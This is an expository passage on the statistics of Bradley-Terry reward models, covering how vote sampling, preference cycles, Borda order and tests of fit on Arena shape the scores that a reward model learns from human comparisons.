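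One test on real data used four reward models, each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, with fixed embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All four models ranked answers from UltraFeedback's test set, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
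|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of a test set from the same source. The margins are also hard to compare because they come from the learned rewards. A dataset whose votes are less noisy can produce larger reward gaps even if its answers differ no more in quality. With only four datasets, the evidence is suggestive at best.

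The training algorithm adds its own bias against close pairs. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined how strongly each vote changes a reward model. For the final layer, the size of the change is

(1 − σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))) × ‖h+ − h−‖,

where h+ and h− are the network's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers. The first factor is the prediction error, which ought to drive learning. The second is the distance between the representations, which is small when the answers are nearly identical. A correct program and a copy with one fatal bug may therefore produce only a weak update, even when the reward model ranks them the wrong way round.

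Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average. They trained two small language models on two datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often reward models rank pairs of answers correctly. Accuracy on reasoning pairs, which had the smallest distances, rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points, and in one of the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on chat pairs fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. In best-of-n tests, reward models trained with NormBT also chose answers that a larger reward model scored higher.

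Reweighting doesn't change the ideal score gap for a single pair, but when the network can't fit all the votes, it changes which ones the network fits more closely, much as a different comparison distribution would. This helps when a small difference between answers is decisive, as with the fatal bug. But NormBT also gives more weight to pairs of nearly identical answers where neither is better, and the votes on those pairs are close to coin flips.

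## What the fit returns when no single score explains the votes

If voters' preferences break the product rule, no set of scores matches every win probability, so a reward model will have some error even with unlimited votes and perfect training. The fitted scores are then a compromise that depends on which pairs voters compared as well as on what they prefer.

### What a preference dataset encodes

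Write P(x, y, y′) for the probability that a randomly drawn record in a preference dataset has prompt x, with answer y preferred and answer y′ rejected. Pukdee and colleagues define the preference distribution as

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

If 3% of the records prefer A to B and 2% prefer B to A, then ω is 60% for A over B. The 5% total measures how often voters saw this pair, which is part of the comparison distribution rather than ω.

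One score per answer can represent these preferences if and only if there is a positive function h for which

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

on every pair in the data. The score is then log h. This is the product rule again, but it applies only to pairs that voters compared. If each prompt has just one pair of answers, and both answers get some votes, a suitable h always exists. Such a dataset can't reveal that voters' preferences break the product rule, however large it is.

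### The closest fit to the pairs that voters saw

When no h exists, training finds the closest approximation, with closeness measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a pair on which a share p of voters prefer the first answer and the model predicts q, this is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when the prediction is exactly right. If 60% of voters prefer A, it is 0.02 for a prediction of 50% and 0.31 for a prediction of 90%. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average of

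KL(ω(y beats y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

over the comparison distribution. The constant reflects how divided the voters are, and no choice of rewards can change it. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the average divergence, in which a pair that makes up 10% of the data counts ten times as much as one that makes up 1%. Pairs that nobody compared don't count at all.

A simulation tested this with votes over 16 items. It started with win probabilities that followed the Bradley-Terry model, then altered them so that no scores could match them, while keeping the closest scores the same. With 131,072 votes, the scores fitted to the original and the altered votes were both within about 0.1 of this shared target on average. The predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original votes and 6.6 points for the altered ones. More votes bring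 the fitted scores closer to the target, but they don't remove the error that arises because no scores can match the altered probabilities.

### Borda order when every pair is equally common

The wins-match condition shows what the compromise looks like. Write c_ij for the share of all votes that compare items i and j, and ω_ij for the probability that a voter prefers i. With unlimited votes, the condition for item i becomes

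Σ_j c_ij ω_ij = Σ_j c_ij σ(s_i − s_j).

If every pair is equally common, the c_ij are all the same and cancel. The left side is then the sum of item i's win probabilities against all the others. Add ½ to both sides, which on the right is the same as including the item's comparison with itself, since σ(0) = ½. The right side becomes G(s_i), where

G(z) = Σ_j σ(z − s_j), summed over all the items.

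G is the same increasing function of z for every item, so an item with a higher average win probability must have a higher score. This average is the item's Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the Bradley-Terry fit orders items by Borda count even when voters differ in ways that are not inputs to the model. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results. The proof also covers a fit with a ridge penalty, which only adds a multiple of s_i to the right side.

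The Borda order can differ from the majority order. Suppose 60% of voters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B beats C with every vote, so B's average win probability is 70%, against 60% for A and 20% for C. The fit therefore ranks B first, with scores of 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C.

| Pair | Share of voters | Predicted share |
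|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B will beat A, although most voters prefer A. Raising A's score would improve this prediction, but it would also increase A's predicted win rate against C, which is already too high. Lowering B's score would help too, but it would reduce B's predicted win rate against C, which is already too low because everyone prefers B to C.

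Without C, the only votes left are 60–40 for A over B, and A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. No voter ranks C first, yet including C changes which answer gets the top score. For a reward model, C might be a weak answer that happened to be sampled for the prompt.

### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The derivation of Borda order needs every pair to be equally common. Otherwise the c_ij don't cancel, each item has its own version of G, and the order can change. In the example, the result depends on how often voters see A and B together:

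| Votes on A–B for each vote on A–C and each on B–C | Fitted result |
|---|---|
| 1 | B leads by 0.31 |
| 2 | A and B tie |
| 3 | A leads by 0.12 |
| Votes on A–B only | A leads by 0.41 |

The voters are the same in every row, and if they had followed the Bradley-Terry model, the rows would agree.

Arena's reweighting removes this dependence on sampling rates. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. The fit then behaves as if every pair were equally common, which restores Borda order. The order still depends on the list of models, since a Borda count averages over the rivals present.

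In reward-model data, a selection procedure often determines which answers are compared. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with either the worst answer or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. They began with a simpler version in which the rejected answer is drawn separately from the N candidates. Because the preferred and rejected answers are then independent, one score can represent the data exactly. That score is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability of being the best of N and its probability of being drawn as a single sample.

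When each individual answer is rare, this score is close to (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the language model's answers that are no better than this one. The scores put answers in the correct order, but the gaps between them depend on N and the answers' ranks among the samples, not on how much better one answer is than another. The gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 45th is 0.7 when N = 2, 2.1 when N = 4 and 10.4 when N = 16. Unless the developer adjusts the KL penalty, a policy trained on the rewards for N = 16 would favour the better answer far more strongly than one trained with N = 2, even though the judge's opinion of the two answers has not changed.

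In the versions developers use, the rejected answer comes from the same N candidates. If the judge never errs, the better answer wins every time two answers are compared, so no finite scores fit the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that for a reward model with bounded scores, the learned gaps approach those of the simpler version as N grows. A real judge's mistakes would also keep the gaps finite, but the size of the gaps would then depend partly on the judge's error rate.

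### When answers cannot have independent scores

The derivation of Borda order also assumes that each item can take any score, but a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates two sources of error. The embedding loss arises when the network gives different answers the same internal representation and so cannot score them differently. The agreement cost is the misfit that remains because no single score can match the vote shares.

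Suppose the network in the A, B, C example can't distinguish B from C, so it gives them equal rewards. A reward gap of 0.41 between A and the other two matches A's 60% against each, so the model fits those two pairs exactly and ranks A first. All the error is in the pair B–C, where the model predicts 50% but every voter prefers B. The divergence on that pair is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for all three pairs together when the network can distinguish B from C. Distinguishing them therefore improves the fit but moves A, the Condorcet winner, from first place to second.

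Dong and colleagues report that in their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi and votes on chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for representations of intermediate size. Limited data or imperfect training probably explains why richer representations did worse. With the best possible fit, they would do at least as well, because the network could give the extra distinctions no weight.

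Shared parameters can also produce rewards that contradict a unanimous vote. This can't happen when each answer's score can be set independently and all voters rank the same answers, with every pair equally common. If everyone ranks A above B, A beats more answers than B does in every voter's ranking, so A has the higher Borda count and therefore the higher score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this guarantee fails when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features and the weights have a limited total size.

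The simplest example has one voter and three answers, with features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter values the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1, and so ranks a first, c second and b last. Both comparisons with a involve a large difference in the first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the available weight on that feature. This gives c a slightly lower reward than b, even though the voter preferred c. Correcting the mistake would barely reduce the loss, because b and c are so similar that their rewards are nearly equal either way.

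With several voters, the weights need no explicit limit, because disagreement penalises large gaps. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that an answer every voter prefers can still receive the lower reward when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. They treat the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. On that reading, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could receive the higher reward.

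The proofs use answers placed specially to make each type of reward function fail, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. As a remedy, Hollender and Kraiczy study changing the comparisons. For weighted-sum rewards, and under further assumptions, the fit preserves unanimous preferences if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, but it still may not follow the majority.

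### Groups that the top of a leaderboard leaves out

A leaderboard can also fail a large group of users while fitting every vote share reasonably well. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with two populations choosing among six language models, a to f. In one, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, users have ten different rankings, each with a, b or c first. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same, with a, b and c on top. Every user in the second population will find their favourite among these three, but 40% of users in the first will find only the three models they like least.

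Local stability fails here. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top-k list meets this condition for every k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, more than the one third allowed.

The two populations produce identical vote shares, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model with another formula for those shares wouldn't help. Distinguishing the populations requires several votes from the same user. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm chooses each user's comparisons based on earlier votes and adds models to the list to serve users it doesn't yet represent. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k.

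They simulated users because they could not run this test on Arena's existing votes. They took the top 20 models from a dataset of 140,000 Arena votes, fitted a ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt, and gave each simulated user a random variation on one of these rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry leaderboard failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation, it failed only for the top five. With the most variation, it passed throughout because no large groups with similar tastes remained. The alternative rankings passed in every case.

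The simulation shows that differences between prompt categories on Arena are large enough to cause the problem if each user asks about only one category. Real users may ask about many things, which would make the groups less distinct. The algorithm's good results come from experiments. Its proof guarantees only that, for a list of k models, at most about 16/k of users prefer an outside model to the whole list, which guarantees nothing when the list has 16 models or fewer.

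### A robot that learns from comparisons

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared a Bradley-Terry fit with known outcome frequencies. In the study, a simulated robot arm pushes a small cube past an object that it must not touch. A language model reads a description of the layout and the push, then gives a probability for each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching the target or falling off the table. The researchers ran every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error to measure how often each outcome occurred. The language model started out accurate, and its estimates of the probability of a hazard on new layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

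They then trained the model further on comparisons. A simulated judge that knew the actual result of one run chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss used the model's own probabilities as the outcomes' strengths.

Truthful comparisons can mislead such a model. Suppose a cube ends up on the left or the right of a table equally often, and never in the middle. The middle is closer to the cube than the left is whenever the cube goes right, and closer than the right is whenever it goes left. All three pairs therefore split 50–50, and the fit gives the middle a probability of one third instead of zero.

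In the experiment, training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 runs for that push. The best Bradley-Terry fit, calculated before training, put 37.9 points there on average. More comparisons did not reduce the error. A different loss that took the judge's rule into account kept the probability on such outcomes close to zero with the same comparisons.

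Some of the misplaced probability went to physically impossible events that counted as hazards, such as a cube that had fallen below the table but was also on it. This made the model too cautious. With the threshold chosen before this training, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. A new threshold corrected this, but choosing one required the true probabilities. With the impossible events excluded, about 29 points of probability still went to outcomes that never occurred, though this made decisions only slightly worse.

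Most of this error comes from treating success in comparisons as a measure of how often something happens, not from a poor fit to the votes. In the left-and-right example, the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes perfectly. Developers of reward models usually avoid this mistake because they use the scores to rank answers, not to estimate frequency.

The order of the outcomes is more relevant to reward models. The researchers drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, so likely outcomes appeared in more comparisons than unlikely ones. The best Bradley-Terry fit then ranked the outcomes differently from the Borda order in 107 of the 153 conditions where the hazard was neither certain nor impossible. The difference can be as small as two rare outcomes swapping places, so this count doesn't measure the harm, but it shows that uneven sampling can change the order in a realistic simulation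 as well as in examples built for the purpose. The experiment covered one task, one language model with 1.5 billion parameters and one simulated judge, which was always truthful.

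## Cycles in votes: where they come from and what they do to scores

In a cycle, most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no ranking can agree with every majority.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

A cycle is an extreme departure from the product rule, and statisticians also define milder ones. Suppose at least half of voters prefer A to B, and at least half prefer B to C. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three conditions that the vote between A and C might meet. The last column shows what each condition requires when 70% of voters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C.

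| Condition | Share for A over C | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two shares | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two shares | At least 70% |
| Bradley-Terry model | Whatever the product rule gives | Exactly 78% |

The Bradley-Terry model requires the strong condition and more. The gap between A's score and C's is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. Neither of these is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either one. The same argument works for Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve, and for any other model in which the probability of winning rises with the gap.

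In the earlier example, 60% of voters ranked the answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. These votes meet the moderate condition but not the strong one, because A beat C with 60% while B beat C with 100%. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, even though the fit didn't return it. If there are no ties, such a ranking exists unless the votes violate the weak condition, and every such violation involves a cycle.

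### Cycles from consistent voters

Votes can form a cycle even if each voter has a consistent ranking. In Condorcet's paradox, a third of voters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters therefore prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

The strength of such a cycle is limited. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. If each voter follows a single ranking, the shares of voters who hold these three preferences therefore add up to at most 200%. This limit is called the triangle inequality.

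If three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with 70% of the votes, the shares add up to 210%. Consistent rankings alone can't explain this total, because a voter who ranks the answers consistently can agree with at most two of the three results, which limits the total to 200%. Random mistakes can't explain it either, since they pull each share towards 50%. At least one voter in ten must therefore have circular preferences.

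### Cycles within one person

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes how a sensible person might come to have cyclic preferences. In its example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so they pick the applicant with the higher IQ only if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise pick the one with more experience. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 118, 120 and 122, and six, four and two years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence. Someone comparing chatbot answers could produce the same kind of cycle by picking the more accurate answer, or the clearer one when both seem about equally accurate.

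Tversky tested this with five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He expected people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, which had similar odds, but the better odds between the two extremes. He screened 18 students, and the eight who seemed likely to do this then chose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but the better odds in 85% of choices between the extremes. Six of the eight students' majority choices formed cycles, and Tversky judged the violation of transitivity statistically significant for five.

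The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, and many researchers later agreed. A 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's significance test and found only one significant violation of transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), raised the more basic objection that a cycle in one person's majority choices may mean only that the person's preferences change. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever meeting place is closer. Because she teaches in a different building each day, her choices over many weeks form the same two-to-one cycle as Condorcet's three groups, even though her preferences are consistent on any given day.

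Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality to test whether people's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. With up to five options, choice shares that satisfy the inequality for every triple always can. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated it significantly. So did 4 of 107 sets of group data from other studies, about as many as chance would produce. In their own replication, 18 unscreened people chose among three sets of gambles, and only one person violated it significantly, in two of the sets.

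In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna responded to this scepticism by designing gambles more likely to produce cycles. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes. In one triple, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

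A hundred students made each choice twice, for 11 such triples. In the triple with the most cycles, 59% of their sets of three choices formed cycles the first time and 60% the second. If people had only consistent rankings and drew one afresh for each choice, at most about 30% of the sets could form cycles. In the other triples, 4% to 35% did. Most of the cycles in the top triple ran in the opposite direction to the one that inspired the design, with people choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. This direction fits regret theory, in which people give disproportionate weight to large differences between prizes.

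The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued that neither majority choices nor the triangle inequality can establish whether individual people's preferences are transitive. Suppose a third of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a third have the reverse cycle, and a third consistently rank X first, Y second and Z third. The pooled shares are 67% for X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z. These shares satisfy the triangle inequality and even strong stochastic transitivity, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences. The triangle inequality can also fail when someone has one fixed ranking but makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

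Birnbaum's alternative is to repeat each choice within a short session and treat any reversal as a mistake. Someone who errs with probability e gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% reversal rate implies a 10% error rate. Given the error rates, one can estimate how many people have each underlying pattern of preferences. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in 3 of the 11 triples, and estimated that 34% to 51% of people had them in those triples. Averaged over all 11 triples, the estimate for the more common direction of cycle was 18%. The error model fitted the triple with the 51% estimate badly, so that estimate is less reliable, though 26 of the 100 students repeated the same cycle both times. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied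 that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), 22 students faced four of these triples 60 times each. Seven students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, but for 20 of the 22 the most common pattern was a consistent ranking. One student switched partway through and finished with eight straight sessions of perfect cycles, but that student's overall choice shares satisfied the triangle inequality in all four triples.

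Response times provide separate evidence. People usually take longer over close choices, where mistakes are also most likely, so if mistakes caused the cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, found that in two existing data sets, 54% and 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity involved only choices that were fast for that person. But someone whose preferences change, like the academic, could also choose quickly every day. They therefore developed a stricter test, which compares the whole distribution of response times for each option and is meant to rule out changing preferences too. They conclude that a substantial share of the violations are genuine, but the test assumes that stronger preferences always produce faster choices.

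The case against Tversky has also weakened. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data and four replications. A model that produces cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants whose choices their models could predict. Together, these studies suggest that most people choose consistently most of the time, but some choose in circles when options trade one attribute against another. The experimenters picked gambles to provoke this, so the rates are a poor guide to how often votes on chatbot answers form cycles.

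Most preference datasets can't show whether individual voters have cyclic preferences, because each person sees a given pair at most once. Asking for rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, hides cycles because a labeler who must rank all the answers can't report one. The right remedy still depends on the source of the cycle. Giving each group of voters its own scores can remove a cycle like Condorcet's but can't represent the preferences of a voter like Tversky's employer.

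### What a cycle does to fitted scores

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% of the vote, and voters compare each pair equally often. Each answer wins 70% of its votes against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three win exactly half their votes. By the wins-match condition, the fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Voters with no preference between the answers would produce the same scores, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell a strong cycle from indifference.

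Now suppose voters see A with B 100 times and each of the other pairs 10 times, still with 70% majorities. A wins 70 votes against B and 3 against C, B wins 30 against A and 7 against C, and C wins 10 of its 20. If C's score is 0, A's is x and B's is −x, A's condition becomes

100σ(2x) + 10σ(x) = 73,

which gives x ≈ 0.36. A is therefore about 0.71 above B, with C halfway between them. The model predicts the most common pair fairly well, giving A 67% against B. But it also predicts that A will beat C and that C will beat B, when 70% of voters prefer the other answer in each case.

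Showing a different pair most often rotates the ranking:

| Pair shown 100 times | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | C | B |
| B–C | B | A | C |
| C–A | C | B | A |

Changing how often voters see each pair can put any of the three answers first or last, even if no voter changes their mind. A modest imbalance is enough to produce a clear ranking. If voters see A and B twice as often as the other pairs, A scores 0.32 higher than B.

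The result is worse when one pair is missing. If nobody compares C with A, scores that put A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C fit the remaining votes perfectly. The model then predicts that 84% of voters will prefer A to C. In fact 70% prefer C, but nothing in the collected votes shows this.

### Splitting votes into a score part and a cyclic part

The combinatorial Hodge decomposition measures how much of a set of votes is cyclic. Write M_ij for the log-odds that item i beats item j. If these are known for every pair of N items, one can always write

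M_ij = (s_i − s_j) + c_ij.

Here s_i is the average of item i's log-odds against all N items, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. The remainder, c_ij, is the cyclic part. Each item's cyclic parts sum to zero over the other items, so its gains against some equal its losses against the rest. Mathematicians call the two parts the gradient and the curl, and the split is unique.

With three items, adding the log-odds from A to B, B to C, and C back to A cancels the scores and leaves three times the cyclic part. In the 70% example, each of the three log-odds is 0.85, so the cyclic part is 0.85 on every pair. All three scores are zero, so the votes contain no overall ranking.

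Showing A and B ten times as often doesn't change this result, because the 70% shares stay the same. But the Bradley-Terry fit turns part of the cycle into a lead for A, because it gives more weight to the pairs that voters saw most often.

Sampling every pair equally doesn't fully solve this. Suppose A beats B with 90%, B beats C with 90%, and C beats A with 60%, and all pairs are equally common:

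| Pair | Share | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part | Gap in the Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| B over C | 90% | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 | −1.19 | 1.60 | −0.83 |

Both methods rank A first and C last, but the fitted gaps are about 30% smaller than those in the score part. They differ because the decomposition averages log-odds while the fit matches average win probabilities, and the logistic curve relating the two is not a straight line. Okahara and colleagues note that this problem is specific to win-or-lose votes. If voters instead reported how much better one answer was, and every pair were equally common, an ordinary fit would recover the score part.

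The Bradley-Terry fit and the decomposition can even rank answers differently. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and C in 90%, while B beats C in 99%. A has the higher average win probability, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first. But 99% is so extreme in log-odds that the decomposition gives B a score of 1.40 and A only 0.87. Most voters prefer A to B, so the decomposition's scores aren't necessarily the ones a developer should want. They also depend heavily on win rates near 0% or 100%, which are the hardest to measure.

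Estimating the decomposition takes far more data than estimating scores alone. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and the decomposition uses 8 numbers for the score part and 28 for the cyclic part. Okahara and colleagues address this with a Bayesian model that keeps the cyclic part near zero unless the data clearly support it, and they apply it to dominance contests between animals.

### Cycles among many answers

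A policy can write an enormous number of different answers to a prompt. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as their number grows. The paper requires only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever answer in a pair the majority prefers. Leaving ties aside, such scores exist if and only if there is no cycle.

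It's enough to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle contains one. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either result between A and C creates a cycle of three. If C wins, the cycle is A, B and C, and if A wins, it is A, C and D.

Liu and colleagues first assume that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With at least three voters and n answers, the probability of a cycle is then at least

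1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A short calculation shows why it rises so quickly. When three voters rank three answers at random, the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18. If we divide 99 answers into 33 separate groups of three, each group has its own independent chance of containing a cycle. The probability that at least one does is about 85%, and with 300 answers it is more than 99%.

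The theorem concerns whether there is at least one cycle, not how common cycles are. In this calculation, 17 of every 18 triples still have a consistent majority order. Liu and colleagues considered three answers and randomly drew the share of voters with each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

Assuming purely random rankings is also unrealistic, since it means the population splits evenly on every pair of answers, however good or bad they are. With many voters, the majorities in any cycle among random rankings would be barely above 50%, and a reward model that gave all the answers equal scores would predict the vote shares almost perfectly.

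Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a positive weight. A voter picks a first choice, with each answer's probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The theorem still holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of voters.

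That dependence matters because under the Luce model, the probability that a voter ranks i above j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i is the weight of answer i, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If all the weights differ, the population's majority preferences have no cycles, and a reward model could represent its win probabilities perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a limited panel of voters sometimes disagrees with the population's majority. If two thirds of the population prefer one answer to another, a panel of three will choose the other answer 26% of the time, while a panel of 101 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. As more answers are added with weights between the same two limits, some weights must become nearly equal. Even a large panel will often misjudge those pairs, but these mistakes do little harm because the answers are nearly equal.

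Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences fully. The theorem supports this for the majority votes of a fixed panel, but it doesn't show that the reward model gets anything important wrong. That would happen only if the population itself had cycles with clear majorities, as in Condorcet's example. The Luce model rules out such cycles when the answers' weights differ, because it assumes that every voter gives an answer the same weight and treats all disagreement as chance.

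Other patterns of disagreement can prevent cycles entirely. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each voter has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. By a classic result in voting theory, an odd number of such voters cannot produce a majority cycle, no matter how many answers there are or how much the voters disagree. Real answers differ in more ways than length, so cycles are possible, but we can only learn how common they are by measuring them in actual votes.

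## How well one score fits real votes on AI answers

Votes can appear to contradict the Bradley-Terry model for three reasons. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, so the product rule requires 69% for A over C. If only 40% prefer A to C, the votes form a true cycle, and no ranking agrees with every majority. If 60% prefer A to C, the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the odds don't multiply, so no set of scores can reproduce the vote shares. If 69% of all possible voters prefer A to C but only a few of them vote, chance can produce either result.

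Chance produces many cycles when votes are few. Suppose the model is exactly right, with A ahead of B by 55% to 45%, B ahead of C by the same margin, and A ahead of C by 60% to 40%. With 21 votes on each pair, the majorities form a cycle about one time in six. With 1,001 votes on each pair, they almost never do. If the three answers are equally good, more votes don't make cycles rarer. Two of the eight possible combinations of majorities are cycles, so about a quarter of such trios will look cyclic. A count of cycles therefore means little without an estimate of how many chance would produce.

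### Testing for an exact fit on Arena

Xing tested whether any set of scores could have produced the votes on Arena, starting from 57,477 battles between 64 language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had a connected group of 32 models, with 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Xing then split the log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part, as in the Hodge decomposition. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares. Chance creates a cyclic part too, so Xing simulated votes from the best Bradley-Terry fit 2,000 times, with the same number of votes on each pair. The simulated cyclic part averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of runs.

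The Bradley-Terry model therefore fits these votes closely, but not exactly. After a rough correction for noise, its best fit loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly as much as predicting 50% for a pair that splits 52–48.

Votes can have a cyclic part in this sense even when a ranking agrees with every majority, if the odds don't multiply, as in the example where all three shares are 60%. Xing found no trio of Arena models that stood out after accounting for the number of trios. The result is evidence that odds fail to multiply somewhere in the data, not that any particular models form a cycle. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, weakened the evidence to a p-value of 0.06, and the evidence disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

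### What more pairwise votes cannot settle

A test like this can detect a misfit without identifying its cause. One possible cause is that a voter's reactions to different answers are correlated, so that someone who likes one formal answer will probably like another. Using a version of Thurstone's model that allows such correlations, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise votes cannot reveal them.

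Suppose voters like three answers, A, B and C, equally on average, so every pair splits 50–50. If their reactions to the answers are independent and equally variable, voters asked for the best of the three will pick each one a third of the time. If instead A and B are almost identical and C is very different, C will win about half the time, and A and B will share the other half. Pairwise votes split 50–50 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

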